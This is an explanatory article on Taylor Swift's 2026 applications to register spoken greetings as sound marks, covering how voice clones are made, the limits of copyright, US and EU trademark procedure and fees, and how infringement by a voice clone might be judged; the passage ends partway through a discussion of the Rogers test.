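# Taylor Swift's Voice Trademarks and the Rights People Have Over AI Copies of Their Voices

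## What Taylor Swift filed, and what there is to protect in a voice

In 2026 TAS Rights Management, the company that manages the American singer Taylor Swift's brand and intellectual property, applied to register short recordings of her saying hello as trademarks. A trademark is a sign that identifies who is behind a product or service. Most are words or logos, but some are sounds, such as NBC's chimes and Netflix's "tu-dum", and these are called sound marks. The applications drew attention far outside trademark law because lawyers read them as a defense against voice clones, which are AI-generated speech or singing made to sound like a particular person. If a singer with Swift's resources has to use trademark law to protect her voice, the more obvious kinds of protection may not help other people much either.

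### The filings

Taylor Swift's company filed three applications with the US Patent and Trademark Office on Friday, April 24, 2026. Two cover recordings of Swift saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor". The third covers a photograph of her on a pink stage with a pink guitar, in an iridescent bodysuit and silver boots (Sherman, 2026, *Taylor Swift files new trademark applications*, Associated Press). *Look What You Made Her Do* (Schliep, 2026) traces the outfit to the "Lover" part of her Eras Tour and notes that Swift had never before tried to register a sensory mark, which is a trademark such as a sound or smell.

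Both clips are rather mundane advertisements. Interaksyon's *Taylor Swift files to trademark her voice, likeness* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, gives their full wording. After the longer greeting, Swift tells listeners they can hear her album *The Life of a Showgirl* on Amazon's music service. After the shorter one, she asks them to save it on Spotify ahead of its release on October 3, 2025. She must therefore have recorded the second clip more than six months before her company filed the trademark applications.

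Each sound application covers particular services. Secure Your Trademark's *Taylor Swift’s AI Voice And Image Trademark Filings*, a post by the trademark attorney Xavier Morales, lists both greetings in class 41 of the international trademark system for classifying goods and services. The services include music information, artist news, and streaming audio and video. Swift's company is therefore claiming the greetings as trademarks for an entertainment business, not claiming her voice for all purposes.

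These filings are applications, not registrations. Sherman wrote that all three "have been approved" and were waiting for an examining attorney, which is confusing because approval normally comes after an examiner has reviewed an application. While an application is waiting for an examiner, the office has only accepted its paperwork as complete. As late as October, the Spanish news agency EFE still described the American filings as requests, so it is safest to treat them as pending. Their current status can be looked up by serial number in the office's public database. Quarles' *Taylor Swift’s Trademark Filings for Her Voice and Image*, a law firm's blog post, gives one of the serial numbers as 99/784,977.

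In July, about three months after Swift filed her American applications, press coverage turned to people who are not famous. TechRadar's *Your voice can be cloned in minutes using AI* began with Swift's filings and asked two legal academics in Britain, Edina Harbinja of the University of Birmingham and Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex, about voice cloning more generally. Some later accounts confuse the July articles with the April filings, but none of this coverage reports that Swift filed anything in July.

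Her company then applied to the European Union's intellectual property office to register "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" as a trademark, which would cover all 27 member states. The application was filed on October 6, according to El Día's *Taylor Swift pide proteger en el mercado europeo su voz* (2026), which carried EFE's report. It is again in class 41. Metro Puerto Rico's *Taylor Swift solicita registrar su voz en Europa* (2026), a fuller copy of the same report, describes the class as covering nearly every way of supplying music and entertainment, from recordings and live shows to news and interviews. EFE mentions neither the shorter greeting nor the photograph. It also reports that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, applied one day earlier to register a recording of herself saying that she is Giorgia Meloni.

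### Where the AI motive comes from

Nearly everyone now explains the filings as a defense against AI, an explanation that began with Josh Gerben, a trademark attorney who does not appear on them. He noticed the applications and wrote about them on Monday, April 27. In Gerben Law's *Taylor Swift Moves to Trademark Her Voice and Image*, he stated flatly that they were "specifically designed to protect Taylor from threats posed by artificial intelligence". The attorney of record is Rebecca Liebowitz of the firm Venable. Neither she nor Swift's representative had answered the Associated Press when it published, and Reuters and the legal news service Law360 also got no response.

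Sherman wrote only that Gerben "theorized" about the purpose of the filings. By October, EFE was giving protection against AI as the reason for them without attributing the claim to anybody.

It is still a reasonable guess, because people have been faking Swift for years. Sherman recalls the pornographic deepfakes that circulated online and the fabricated endorsement of Donald Trump that Trump reposted during the 2024 campaign, and the Reuters story also mentions false advertising. The actor Matthew McConaughey is a close precedent. He had secured eight US trademarks by January 2026, including a sound mark for "Alright, alright, alright", and his lawyers did say publicly that they wanted to stop unauthorized AI uses of his voice and likeness, and to protect him as he developed his own AI projects. But Swift's company routinely registers album titles, merchandise and tour names, and it might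 want to protect a greeting it uses in advertisements for reasons unrelated to AI. That explanation seems weaker, because a spoken hello is a strange addition to such a list in 2026, but nobody outside her circle can rule it out.

Swift has lately come closer to addressing the subject herself. In mid-November, at a virtual press conference for the Golden Globes, she praised other singers' albums and said that human artists are "still winning" (Galindo, 2026, *Taylor Swift Says Humans Are 'Still Winning' at Making Music*, TheWrap). She said more on December 2, in a *Hollywood Reporter* cover interview conducted by the actress Julia Roberts. As background, Inquisitr's *Taylor Swift cites fake pictures of Travis Kelce wedding* (2026) reports that AI-made pictures of Swift's wedding in July had been circulating. In the interview, which Giella quoted in Newsweek's *Taylor Swift Wants to Protect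 Her Music From AI*, Swift said that she would do whatever she needed to keep AI and other people from repurposing her music, that artists have to defend themselves against "words we never said", and that "we still need guardrails and gatekeeping".

The phrase about words never said fits a voice clone fairly closely. But Swift doesn't connect the remark to her trademark applications in either Giella's account or Inquisitr's, and no report of the filings quotes her or her company on their purpose. The evidence that concern about AI motivated the filings is stronger in December than it was in April, but that motive is still an inference.

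Lawyers also disagree about how far such a trademark could reach. Trademark law covers confusingly similar imitations of a registered mark as well as exact copies, so Gerben thinks Swift could use the greetings to protect more than the greetings. "It's about the voice itself", he wrote, and she could argue that anything an AI makes in that voice violates her rights. He grants that no court has tested the idea. Bess Morgan, a brand-protection lawyer quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Look What You Made Her Do* (2026), takes a much narrower view. She says such a mark protects "a discrete phrasing of words said in a certain way", but not other words in the same tone or pitch. Gerben's argument would stretch a greeting of a few words a long way, and the reasons to try it are how clones are made and what copyright doesn't cover.

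### How a voice clone is made

A typical cloning system works in three steps. First, a program called an encoder converts a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. Developers train the encoder on recordings of thousands of people until two clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. The resulting list captures what stays constant when a person talks, such as the resonance of the throat and mouth and the usual range of pitch, but not the particular words.

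In the second step, a speech generator takes the list of numbers and any text the user types, and predicts how the sound should change from moment to moment if that speaker were reading the text. In the third step, another program turns the prediction into an audible waveform. If the user changes the text but keeps the numbers, the result is the new text in the same voice.

Some newer systems have no separate encoder. The user gives the model a voice sample directly, and the model continues in that voice. Cloned singing often starts from a real performance by someone else. Software keeps the melody, words and timing but replaces the singer's voice with the target's.

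TechRadar says cloning a voice takes "just a few minutes" of audio. That is a reasonable figure for a good clone from consumer tools, but less can work. In January 2023, Microsoft described VALL-E, a research system that used three-second samples to imitate speakers who weren't in its training data. Longer samples mainly improve the quality, because they include how the person sounds when excited, tired or asking a question. A voicemail greeting or one short video may be enough for a crude clone, so ordinary people can't protect themselves much by limiting recordings of their voice, and a singer with a twenty-year catalog can't do so at all.

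The legally important feature of this process is that it produces new sound. The sample guides the generator, but the output normally contains no segment of the sample.

### Song, recording, performance and voice

When people say that someone has stolen a singer's voice they may mean any of four things, and the law treats them very differently.

The song is the words and the melody, and its copyright belongs first to whoever wrote it. The recording is one particular set of captured sounds and has its own copyright, which often belongs to a record company. Swift's career illustrates the difference. As Giella recounts, she re-recorded several of her early albums, and in May 2025 she bought the original master recordings of her first six albums from the investment firm Shamrock Capital. She could release the re-recordings while another company still owned the originals because they were new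 recordings of the same songs.

The performance is the act of singing or speaking on a particular occasion. Harbinja points out that performers' rights may protect it. In Britain and a number of other countries, these rights let performers object to certain uses of their performances.

All of these have Swift's voice in common. Her voice is how she sounds whatever she is saying, and it exists whether or not anyone is recording. Harbinja says that people do not usually own their voice in the way that they own a song or a sound recording. Guadamuz says of the position in the UK, "no, you don't own your own voice".

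In *Taylor Swift just exposed a blind spot in AI law*, Lim (2026), a law professor at Penn State, imagines a company that advertises perfume with an AI-generated voice like Swift's. If the company's own copywriter wrote the script, the advertisement contains no words or melody of hers, so it does not copy a song. It does not copy a recording either, because the generator produced the sounds. Swift never read the script, so there is no performance of it for her to control. The company has taken only her voice, and copyright, in Lim's words, gives her no "general right to control anything that sounds like her".

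Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act expressly limits the right in a sound recording so that it does not cover a separate recording of other sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original. Congress adopted the rule in the 1970s, when skilled human singers made the imitations. The rule allowed Swift to make new versions of her old albums that come very close to the originals, and it now favors the perfume company.

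The result changes if the clone sings one of Swift's existing songs. The company has then copied the words and melody, so the songwriting copyright applies, though the copyright in her recording still does not. If the company plays a few seconds of the real track under the clone, it has copied the recording too. Copyright can therefore apply to some voice clones, but only because of what they sing or what plays behind them. It protects people who aren't musicians least, since most clones of an ordinary person will say things that person never wrote or recorded.

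### Training and output

A recording of someone's voice can enter a cloning system in two ways. The developer may include it among the many recordings used to train the model to produce speech in general, or a user may upload it to the finished model as the sample to imitate. A user with a clip from an interview can clone Swift's voice with a model that was never trained on her recordings, and a model that was trained on them may never produce anything that sounds like her. Proof that a company trained on a voice therefore does not establish that a given clip imitates it, and a user who made an imitation cannot defend it by showing that the developer never trained on that voice.

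Most legal claims about AI training are about copying. Lim gives the example of the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training their systems on its journalism and for outputs that reproduced it. People who want to bring a claim over their voice must first find out what happened, and Harbinja notes that rights holders often do not know whether a developer used their material, where the training took place, or whether anyone made a legally relevant copy in a country where they could sue. A bill before the US Congress, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright holders seek a subpoena for records of their own works in a model's training data, but Giella reports that neither chamber has passed it. It would also do little for a podcast guest, who usually owns no copyright in the episode. Guadamuz sees "no good legal recourse" in Britain for a person whose voice is used to train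 an AI, particularly if the developer had lawful access to the recording.

Output is easier to deal with in one respect, because the person can play the clip and hear what is wrong with it, though finding out who made it may be harder. The clip usually copies nothing that copyright protects, so the complaint needs another legal basis. Harbinja would ask whether the clip appropriates the person's identity, falsely implies an endorsement or misleads the public. She adds that the legal label for the wrong varies with the country and the context.

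False endorsement is a claim that someone wrongly implied that a person approved of a product or service. Passing off is a British claim against misrepresentation that damages the goodwill of a business or a known person. The right of publicity, under the laws of individual US states, lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness and often voice. Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would add a federal right over digital replicas, the statutory term for realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance.

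The table sorts the existing claims by what a court or regulator would have to decide, and applies each to Lim's perfume advertisement.

| Kind of claim | Question to decide | Main legal routes | The perfume advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Did someone reproduce a protected song, recording or performance? | Copyright, performers' rights | Probably not, if the script and the sounds are new |
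| Confusion | Would buyers probably think that Swift made or approved the product? | Trademark, false endorsement, passing off | Quite possibly, if listeners take the voice for hers |
| Commercial use of identity | Did someone use a recognizable person's voice to sell something without permission? | Right of publicity | Yes, in a state whose law covers imitations of a voice |
| Handling of personal data | Did someone collect or process recordings of an identifiable person without a lawful basis? | Data protection law, mainly in Europe and the UK | Depends on where and how the company made the clone |
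| Deception | Did the clip mislead people about who was speaking or what they were buying? | Consumer protection, fraud | Depends on what the company told its audience |

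## How to register a spoken phrase as a trademark

In the United States, anyone who uses a spoken phrase to sell something can apply to register it. The application goes to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), costs a few hundred dollars and takes most of a year if nothing goes wrong. The hard part is showing that the phrase works as a brand, meaning that people who hear it think of one particular business. Swift's files are a useful guide to the procedure because other applicants, such as podcasters, would face the same rules and fees.

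### Choosing the phrase and the services

Each application covers one mark, so Swift's two greetings needed two applications. *Taylor Swift’s ‘Bad Blood’ With AI Proves Sound Trademarks’ Rise* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers from the firm Reed Smith, advises applicants to pick a short, distinctive phrase and use it consistently across their promotions.

Swift's greetings are short, but accounts differ on how much of each clip is the mark. The Law360 article that quotes Loeb & Loeb's Bess Morgan describes each mark as the whole advertisement, including the album title. The Reed Smith lawyers treat only the opening words as the mark and the rest of the clip as evidence of how Swift uses it. Their reading makes more commercial sense, because an advertisement for one album is out of date within months, but Swift can reuse the greeting for later albums.

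The applicant must also list the services that the phrase will identify, and the list limits the right. Swift's sound applications describe a website where visitors can play, but not download, recordings in the field of a musical artist. *Best Practices for Demonstrating Distinctiveness of Nontraditional Trademarks* (Polcyn, 2025) reports that USPTO examiners warned against claiming a long list of services when they met a committee of the International Trademark Association in 2025. A long list makes it harder to prove that the public connects the sound with every service on it, and the examiner may doubt that the applicant really means to offer them all.

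It's worth searching for similar marks before paying, because the examiner will search for them too. The office refused even Swift's application for the album title "The Life of a Showgirl" because a cabaret performer had already registered "Confessions of a Showgirl", according to Gerben Law's *Taylor Swift’s Trademark for ‘Life of a Showgirl’ Refused by USPTO*. Both greeting clips mention that album, but the refusal needn't affect them if the mark is only the greeting. Sounds have been easier to search for since February 2026, when the office began indexing them with its design search codes, according to a public briefing that March (USPTO, 2026).

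Finally, the applicant chooses a filing basis, which is either current use of the phrase in trade or a plan to use it. Applicants who already use the phrase send proof with the application, while those who only plan to use it can send proof later for an extra fee. Swift's company supplied recordings of the greetings in use, which suggests it filed on the basis of current use.

### The recording, the description and the specimen

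An applicant for a sound mark uploads a recording of it and describes it in words, instead of submitting the drawing required for a word mark or logo. The description can be technical. IP & Media Law Updates' *Taylor Swift and Her Mastermind Strategy of Using Trademark Law* quotes part of the description for a yell that the singer Pitbull registered in 2019, in which a man yells "EEEEEEEYOOOOOO" in falsetto with the "E" drawn out. In the description of Matthew McConaughey's "Alright, alright, alright," the second syllable is higher in pitch than the first in the first two words and lower in the third.

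Neither description identifies the speaker as anything more than a man, because the applicant is registering a particular sound. Stuart Casey, a London lawyer quoted in Complete Music Update's *Taylor Swift seeks to trademark her voice to combat AI clones* (2026), expects an accurate description to be one of the challenges for Swift's team. The office often has to ask applicants to change their descriptions, and at the March briefing it announced that its filing system would offer optional drafts written by AI.

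The specimen is a separate piece of evidence that must show the phrase being used to sell the services. USPTO's *TMEP 904.03(f)* (2024), part of the manual that examiners follow, requires enough of the audio or video to show that use. Audio can be an MP3 or WAV file of up to 5 MB, and video files can be up to 30 MB. A podcaster could send the first minute of an episode, including the greeting and the start of the show that follows.

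Swift's specimens are the promotional clips for Amazon and Spotify, each of which opens with the greeting. Advertisements are acceptable specimens for services, but the Reed Smith lawyers note that they must show "a direct association between the mark and the services". An examiner might question that association because the clips send listeners to Amazon and Spotify, while the application claims a website of recordings by a musical artist. Swift's lawyers could answer that the service is supplying her recordings, which the clips promote. This difference isn't an obvious reason to refuse the application, but it shows how closely a specimen has to match the listed services.

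Registering a sound as a trademark used to be harder for goods than for services, because a sound can't be printed on a package. In a 2023 case about the battery maker Duracell, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the US Patent and Trademark Office's internal tribunal, accepted that a sound played in a shop can count as a display associated with the goods.

### Consent

A mark that includes a living person's name or likeness needs that person's written consent, and the USPTO charges an extra $100 per class if the application leaves it out (*Additional fees for trademark applications*). Swift had to consent because the applicant is her company, and Quarles reports that the voice clip came with her express consent. A podcaster who applies in her own name and personally signs the form consents by doing so.

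The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, requires a person's consent to register a mark that includes their name, portrait or signature. This rule does not mention voices, so it might not require a studio to get an actor's consent before registering the actor's catchphrase, if the phrase doesn't include a name. The actor could still object under another rule, which bars marks that falsely suggest a connection with a person, but would have to notice the application first.

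### What it costs

The main fees come from USPTO's *Trademark fee information*. All those in the table are for one phrase in one class.

| Fee | When it falls due | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic application | At filing | $350 |
| Describing the services in the applicant's own words instead of choosing from the office's list | At filing | $200 |
| Leaving out required information | At filing or during examination | $100 |
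| Proof of use, if the applicant filed before using the phrase | Before registration | $150 |
| Each extension of time to send that proof | Before registration | $125 |
| Declaration that the phrase is still in use | Between the fifth and sixth years after registration | $325 |
| Renewal, with another declaration of use | Between the ninth and tenth years | $650 |

A careful applicant who already uses the phrase pays $350 to register it, or $1,325 in total through the first renewal. An applicant who files before using the phrase pays $500 and $1,475 instead, if no extensions are needed. Swift's company must have paid at least $700 for the two greetings.

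Lawyers cost extra, and their bill will often be larger than the filing fee. The USPTO does not normally refund its fees when an application fails. Its director, John Squires, called $350 "a bargain" in a speech to trademark lawyers on May 4, 2026 (Squires (2026), in *Remarks by Director Squires*). He also said the office was exploring pilot programs to let young athletes and first-time applicants defer the fee until they had an endorsement deal. $350 is a reasonable price for a right that covers the whole country, but Squires's agency is funded by fees, and he predicted in the same speech that personal brands could bring it 100,000 more filings a year.

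### The examiner, and what "approved" means

Once filed, the application gets a serial number and waits for an examining attorney. USPTO's *Examination of your application* describes what follows. An examiner who finds no problem approves the mark for publication. Otherwise, the examiner sends an office action, a letter that explains the refusal and may suggest a fix. The applicant normally has three months to reply. If the reply doesn't solve the problem, the examiner issues a final refusal, which the applicant can appeal to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. An applicant who misses the deadline loses the application but can petition to revive it for $250.

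Swift's marks were not yet registered in April, when the Associated Press story, which PBS also carried, called her applications "approved." No examiner had been assigned, and a mark that passes examination must still go through publication before it is registered.

In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, applicants waited an average of 4.45 months for an examiner's first response and 10.03 months in total for the office to register a mark, allow it or record it as abandoned, according to USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026). The second average leaves out the slowest cases, because the standard measure excludes applications that the office suspended or that went to a dispute before the Board, according to USPTO's *Trademarks Data at a glance*.

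At those speeds, Swift's company would have heard from an examiner in early September 2026 and would get a final result in late February 2027. A lawyer at the British firm gunnercooke described the applications as still pending on July 7 (OMara (2026), in *AI can clone your voice*), and the October coverage of the European filing mentions no decision. No published report describes an examiner's action on either greeting. This is weak evidence that no action has been taken, because office actions go into the public file without being announced and a routine one might not make the news.

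### Is a greeting a brand or just a greeting?

If an examiner objects to Swift's greetings, it will most likely be because they are ordinary speech. The basic test for sounds comes from a 1978 Board decision about a radio station that wanted to register the ringing of a ship's bell. As TMCA quotes the decision, the sound must have "a definitive shape or arrangement" and must make listeners associate it with a service. The examining manual also requires a sound mark to be "arbitrary, unique or distinctive", as quoted by Alt Legal, and calls for skepticism about commonplace sounds.

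A recorded greeting easily has a definite shape, but its association with a single source is harder to establish. Anyone called Taylor might begin a phone call with "Hey, it's Taylor", and a person who hears those words at the start of an advertisement may take them only as an introduction. The Reed Smith lawyers write that consumers must perceive the phrase as identifying a single source, "not just everyday speech".

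The best-known spoken greeting on the register is probably AOL's "You've got mail", which appears in the USPTO's *Trademark sound mark examples*. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that AOL could not stop its rival AT&T from using the words "You Have Mail", because AT&T used them simply to tell people that they had mail. So a company can register a recording of everyday words without gaining control over the words themselves.

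The same list includes "KIIS FM", which a radio broadcaster registered for radio broadcasting. That may be a closer comparison for Swift, because a station's name spoken on air tells listeners whose program they are hearing. "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" also tells listeners whom they are hearing, but "Hey, it's Taylor" does so only for those who recognize the voice or already know which Taylor to expect. The longer greeting therefore looks likely to qualify, and the shorter one is less certain. However, if the longer one qualifies because it contains her name, its registration may be only weak evidence of how distinctive her voice is.

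Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. OMara reports that some doubt the phrases are distinctive enough to be trademarks. The Reed Smith lawyers expect more trouble from challenges after registration than from the examiner. In a May speech, ten days after Swift's company filed, Squires, the head of the office, listed "Hey, it's Taylor" and McConaughey's phrase alongside famous "badges of origin" such as the golden arches and the swoosh. His remark does not bind the examiner, who has to decide on the evidence in the file, but it suggests that he likes the idea of registering such phrases.

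### Proving that the public has learned the phrase

An applicant can still register a phrase that is not distinctive from the start by proving acquired distinctiveness, meaning that the public has come to treat the phrase as a brand through exposure. Ladas & Parry, a law firm, notes that sounds usually need this proof. Marshall Gerstein's *Music to Your Ears* describes a spectrum from arbitrary sounds to imitations of commonplace sounds, which always need it. An applicant with a spoken greeting should probably expect to need it too.

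According to Polcyn's account of the 2025 meeting, examiners "love a properly constructed survey", which means one that asks actual customers neutral questions and plays them the sound as they would hear it in the market. The applicant must submit the full survey and its method, not just selected results. Professional surveys are often too expensive at this stage. The examiners were somewhat skeptical of surveys that applicants design themselves and run on a platform such as Qualtrics, but they can accept good ones. They are also suspicious of recognition rates of 90 percent or more.

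Other evidence is cheaper. News stories and social media comments help if they mention the sound itself and not only the product. Advertising also helps if it draws customers' attention to the sound, as UPS did for its color with the slogan "What can brown do for you?" Total spending on advertising proves little unless the applicant can show how much of it promoted the sound. The examiners recommended sending the best evidence with the application instead of waiting for a refusal, and they urged applicants to include an index because a 500-page PDF is no help without one.

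Under the Lanham Act, the office may also accept five years of substantially exclusive and continuous use as initial evidence that a mark has become distinctive. This could help a small, long-running podcast that can't afford surveys. An applicant who can't yet prove distinctiveness may be able to use the Supplemental Register, a second list for marks that could become distinctive later. Registration there gives weaker rights, but it can block some applications for similar marks.

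Swift has an unusual difficulty with this kind of evidence. She has plenty of proof that people recognize her, but much of it wouldn't help because the examiner would want proof that people recognize the greeting as a brand for her recordings. News coverage since April does mention the greeting specifically, but most of it discusses the greeting as a legal tactic.

### McConaughey and Richie

McConaughey had an easier case. He first said "Alright, alright, alright" in the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*, and the public had associated the phrase with him for more than thirty years when the office registered it in late 2025. The phrase doesn't contain his name, so it had to become distinctive through how he says it and how long he has been saying it. That makes it a better precedent for protecting a manner of speaking than Swift's greetings would be. His eight registrations also include motion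 marks, which protect short moving images, such as a clip of him standing on a porch and another of him sitting in front of a Christmas tree.

On June 11, 2026, the singer Lionel Richie filed four applications for recordings of himself singing the choruses of "Hello", "All Night Long (All Night)", "Easy" and "Say You, Say Me" (Varvaris (2026), in *Lionel Richie Files To Trademark His Voice & Choruses Of Hit Singles*). These are harder to register because people know the choruses as songs. Almost everybody who hears "Hello, is it me you're looking for?" knows who is singing, but Richie has to show that people also take the chorus as a sign of who is behind some other product or service.

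The Reed Smith lawyers note that a studio can probably protect a tagline it uses to promote a film, but a line of dialogue that appears only in the film is part of the product. A chorus looks more like the dialogue. Richie could improve his position by using the recordings as a signature for something else, such as a tour or a radio show. Casey raises the same objection to Swift's greetings, and he thinks her team must show that they are not simply part of her "product". The objection is weaker in her case because the greetings come from advertisements, not songs.

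### Publication, registration and keeping the mark

Once the examiner approves a mark, the office publishes it in its *Official Gazette*, and anyone who believes the registration would harm them has 30 days to oppose it or ask for more time. In February 2026, Swift's company opposed a logo for "Swift Home" whose lettering resembled her signature, and the applicant abandoned the logo, according to IP & Media Law Updates. Any other performer called Taylor could in principle oppose "Hey, it's Taylor". An opposition works like a small lawsuit before the Board and can add a year or more to the process.

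If nobody opposes the mark, or the opposition fails, the office registers it, provided it is already in use. An applicant who filed before using the phrase gets a notice of allowance instead and has six months to send proof of use. Paid extensions can extend the deadline to three years after the notice.

A registration can last forever, but only if the owner keeps using the mark and files the declarations in the table above, each with a fresh specimen. An owner who stops using a greeting therefore can't keep its registration for use against future clones. Declarations can be filed up to six months late for another $100 per class. The office also audits registrations, and from the 2024 fiscal year to March 2026 its audits led it to cancel 902 registrations and remove goods or services from 3,527.

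### How the European Union differs

The European Union's trademark system requires much less evidence at the start. The applicant uploads a sound file and lists the goods and services, but does not have to describe the sound in words, supply a specimen or otherwise show use. But once a mark has been on the register for five years, anyone can ask the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) to revoke it for lack of genuine use.

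EUIPO examiners also have a narrower job. They check whether the mark is distinctive, but they do not refuse it because it resembles an earlier one. The owner of the earlier mark has to object within three months of publication. A conflict like the one over "Showgirl" would therefore reach the office only if the cabaret performer objected.

Distinctiveness can be as hard to prove in the EU as in America, at least for sounds without words. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal to register the sound of a drink can opening, followed by fizzing. But in 2025 it overturned the refusal of a four-note jingle, about two seconds long, from Berlin's public transport company. The EU's trademark offices have agreed on a simpler test for speech, under which a recording of a clearly pronounced distinctive word is itself distinctive. This should help "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", again because of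 the name. Acquired distinctiveness is harder to prove than in the US, because the evidence must cover every part of the EU where the mark wasn't distinctive to begin with.

Metro Puerto Rico reported that Swift's company filed for that greeting in class 41. International rules give an applicant who files in one country six months to file in others and claim the original filing date. Counting from April 24, the company had until October 24. Its European application is dated October 6, so it could have claimed the earlier date, but EFE's report doesn't mention whether it did.

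If it did, the American date would put it ahead of Giorgia Meloni's application. Otherwise El Día is right that the Italian prime minister applied a day earlier. The EUIPO record shows that she applied in her own name on October 5 (Stan (2026), in *Giorgia Meloni applies to trademark her voice against AI deepfakes*). The order has no legal importance, since nobody will confuse the two recordings.

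Meloni's mark is a four-second recording in which she says "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" twice. It builds on a line from a 2019 rally speech, "Io sono Giorgia", which became a disco track and then the title of her autobiography. Her application covers three classes, including downloadable recordings, publishing and the organization of political rallies. Swift has not stated her motive, but Meloni's office described her filing as protection against deepfakes. However, the fakes Meloni has publicly complained about were mostly pictures, which a sound mark would not have helped her fight. She brought a civil case in 2024 over pornographic deepfake images, and in May 2026 she warned about manipulated photographs of herself.

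Under the fees that the EU office introduced in 2016, an online application costs €850 for one class, €50 more for a second and €150 for each additional class. At those rates, Swift would pay €850 and Meloni €1,050, before any lawyer's fees, for protection in 27 countries. Stan found Meloni's application still under examination on October 9. Neither woman can have a European registration yet, because the three-month objection period could not have ended by early December.

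### Whether a teacher, a podcaster or a voice actor should apply

Squires told his audience in May that millions of people now "operate as brands", and his office had gone to the National Football League's draft in April to explain trademarks to young athletes. He was more cautious in the announcement of that campaign, USPTO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office to bring trademark and brand protection education*, where he spoke of helping people decide "whether a federal trademark application makes sense for them". Many people don't sell anything under a spoken phrase, so applying to register one doesn't make sense for them.

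The clearest example of someone who could not register her phrase is a schoolteacher who only teaches at a school and greets her class with the same words every morning. Even if every pupil can imitate her, the school provides the lessons and she does not use the greeting to sell them, so she would have no honest specimen to file. Putting the greeting on a web page for a week would not help, because the law requires real use in the ordinary course of trade and she must sign a declaration that her statements are true. If she also sells recorded courses and opens each one with the phrase, she has a business that a trademark can identify, and her position is much like a podcaster's.

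A podcaster is the best candidate of the three. The show is an entertainment or educational service in class 41, the greeting opens every episode, and any episode can serve as a specimen. It doesn't matter much whether the podcast is free, as long as the public can listen to it. The greeting should include the name of the show or something equally unusual, because many other shows open with "Hi everyone, welcome back." For $350, she might get a useful right against a fake episode that copies her opening. But she should probably register the name of the show as a word mark first, since that covers the name in any voice.

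Voice actors have the most to lose from cloning, but trademark registration does little for them because the words they speak usually identify a client's product. If a voice actor records a slogan for a bank, listeners learn to connect it with the bank, and the bank is the one that can register it. She could register a spoken signature that opens her demo reel and use it to advertise her voice-over services. But a company that clones her voice to avoid paying her has no reason to copy the signature, because it wants the voice to read its own script. Gerhardt and Lee (2024) note that copyright registration is cheaper and easier than trademark registration. But it wouldn't stop the company either, since the Copyright Office sometimes refuses very short sounds, and a clone reading a new script doesn't copy a recording. She would do better to spend the money on having a lawyer review her contracts.

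## How to judge whether a voice clone infringes a trademark

As of early December 2026, no reported court ruling has decided whether an AI voice clone infringes a registered recording of someone's spoken voice, such as a greeting. Any prediction has to rely on the ordinary infringement test and on court decisions about other things, including a dog toy and a baseball calendar.

### From a valid mark to a mistaken buyer

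An infringement claim first requires a valid mark. Registration is prima facie evidence of validity, so a court treats the mark as valid unless the defendant proves otherwise. The owner of an unregistered mark can also sue, but must first prove that the public treats the sign as a brand.

In the closest case so far, two voice actors failed at this point. Lovo, a company that sells AI narration, bought recordings from Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage and then sold clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims, though some of their other claims survived. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, the judge saw no reason to exclude voices from trademark law altogether and did not require the actors to be celebrities. But clients paid the actors for the sound of their narration, so the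 judge treated their voices as the product and not as a brand. Registering a signature phrase would have given them a valid mark only in that phrase, and Lovo's customers wanted the voices for other scripts.

The defendant must also have used the mark in trade, to sell, distribute or advertise something, so cloning Swift's greeting for a friend's voicemail does not qualify. This requirement is harder to apply to AI companies. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) interprets the Lovo decision to mean that a clone alone creates no false association if nobody uses it to endorse or promote anything. On that reading, a company that only sells a tool able to imitate Swift has a much stronger defense than one that plays her cloned greeting in its own advertisements.

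The court then compares the mark with what the defendant used. It considers the overall impression on buyers who remember the original imperfectly, so small changes don't help the defendant much. A clone that says "Hi, Taylor Swift here" would probably be close enough. The impression comes mostly from the name and the voice. The ordinary words in the greeting contribute little, especially now that other performers are applying to register similar ones. In June 2026 the Backstreet Boys' company applied to register "hi, we're the Backstreet Boys", according to *A new era of protection* (Abramovitch, Chernyak and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers disagree about what happens when a clone uses only the voice.

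Relatedness is how close the defendant's goods are to the services listed in the registration. A fake podcast episode is an easy case for the podcaster because the fake and the real show are the same kind of service. Cookware is very different from Swift's website of recordings. But the Lanham Act also covers mistakes about sponsorship and approval, and people know that singers endorse all kinds of products, so this difference matters less for Swift than it would for a podcaster few cookware buyers have heard of.

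Judges use all of this to decide whether buyers would probably be mistaken about who made or approved the product. Similarity and relatedness are factors in that decision, not separate hurdles, but a claim that is very weak on either usually fails. Judges also consider how well known the mark is, how carefully people shop for the product, whether anyone has actually been mistaken, and what the defendant intended. Surveys can matter a great deal. Swift's lawyers might play the advertisement to people who buy cookware and ask who approved it, then play a version in a different voice to a second group. The difference between the groups' answers would show how much of the confusion the clone causes.

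### What the dog toy case changed

Before 2023, a defendant who had used someone's mark in a song or film could often use the *Rogers* test to end the case before the court considered whether the use was likely to confuse people. The test comes from Ginger Rogers's lawsuit over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian cabaret dancers who imitate her and Fred Astaire. Under the test, a trademark claim against an expressive work fails unless the mark has no artistic relevance to the work or its use explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. Both are hard to show. The toymaker Mattel, for example, lost its case over the pop song "Barbie Girl".

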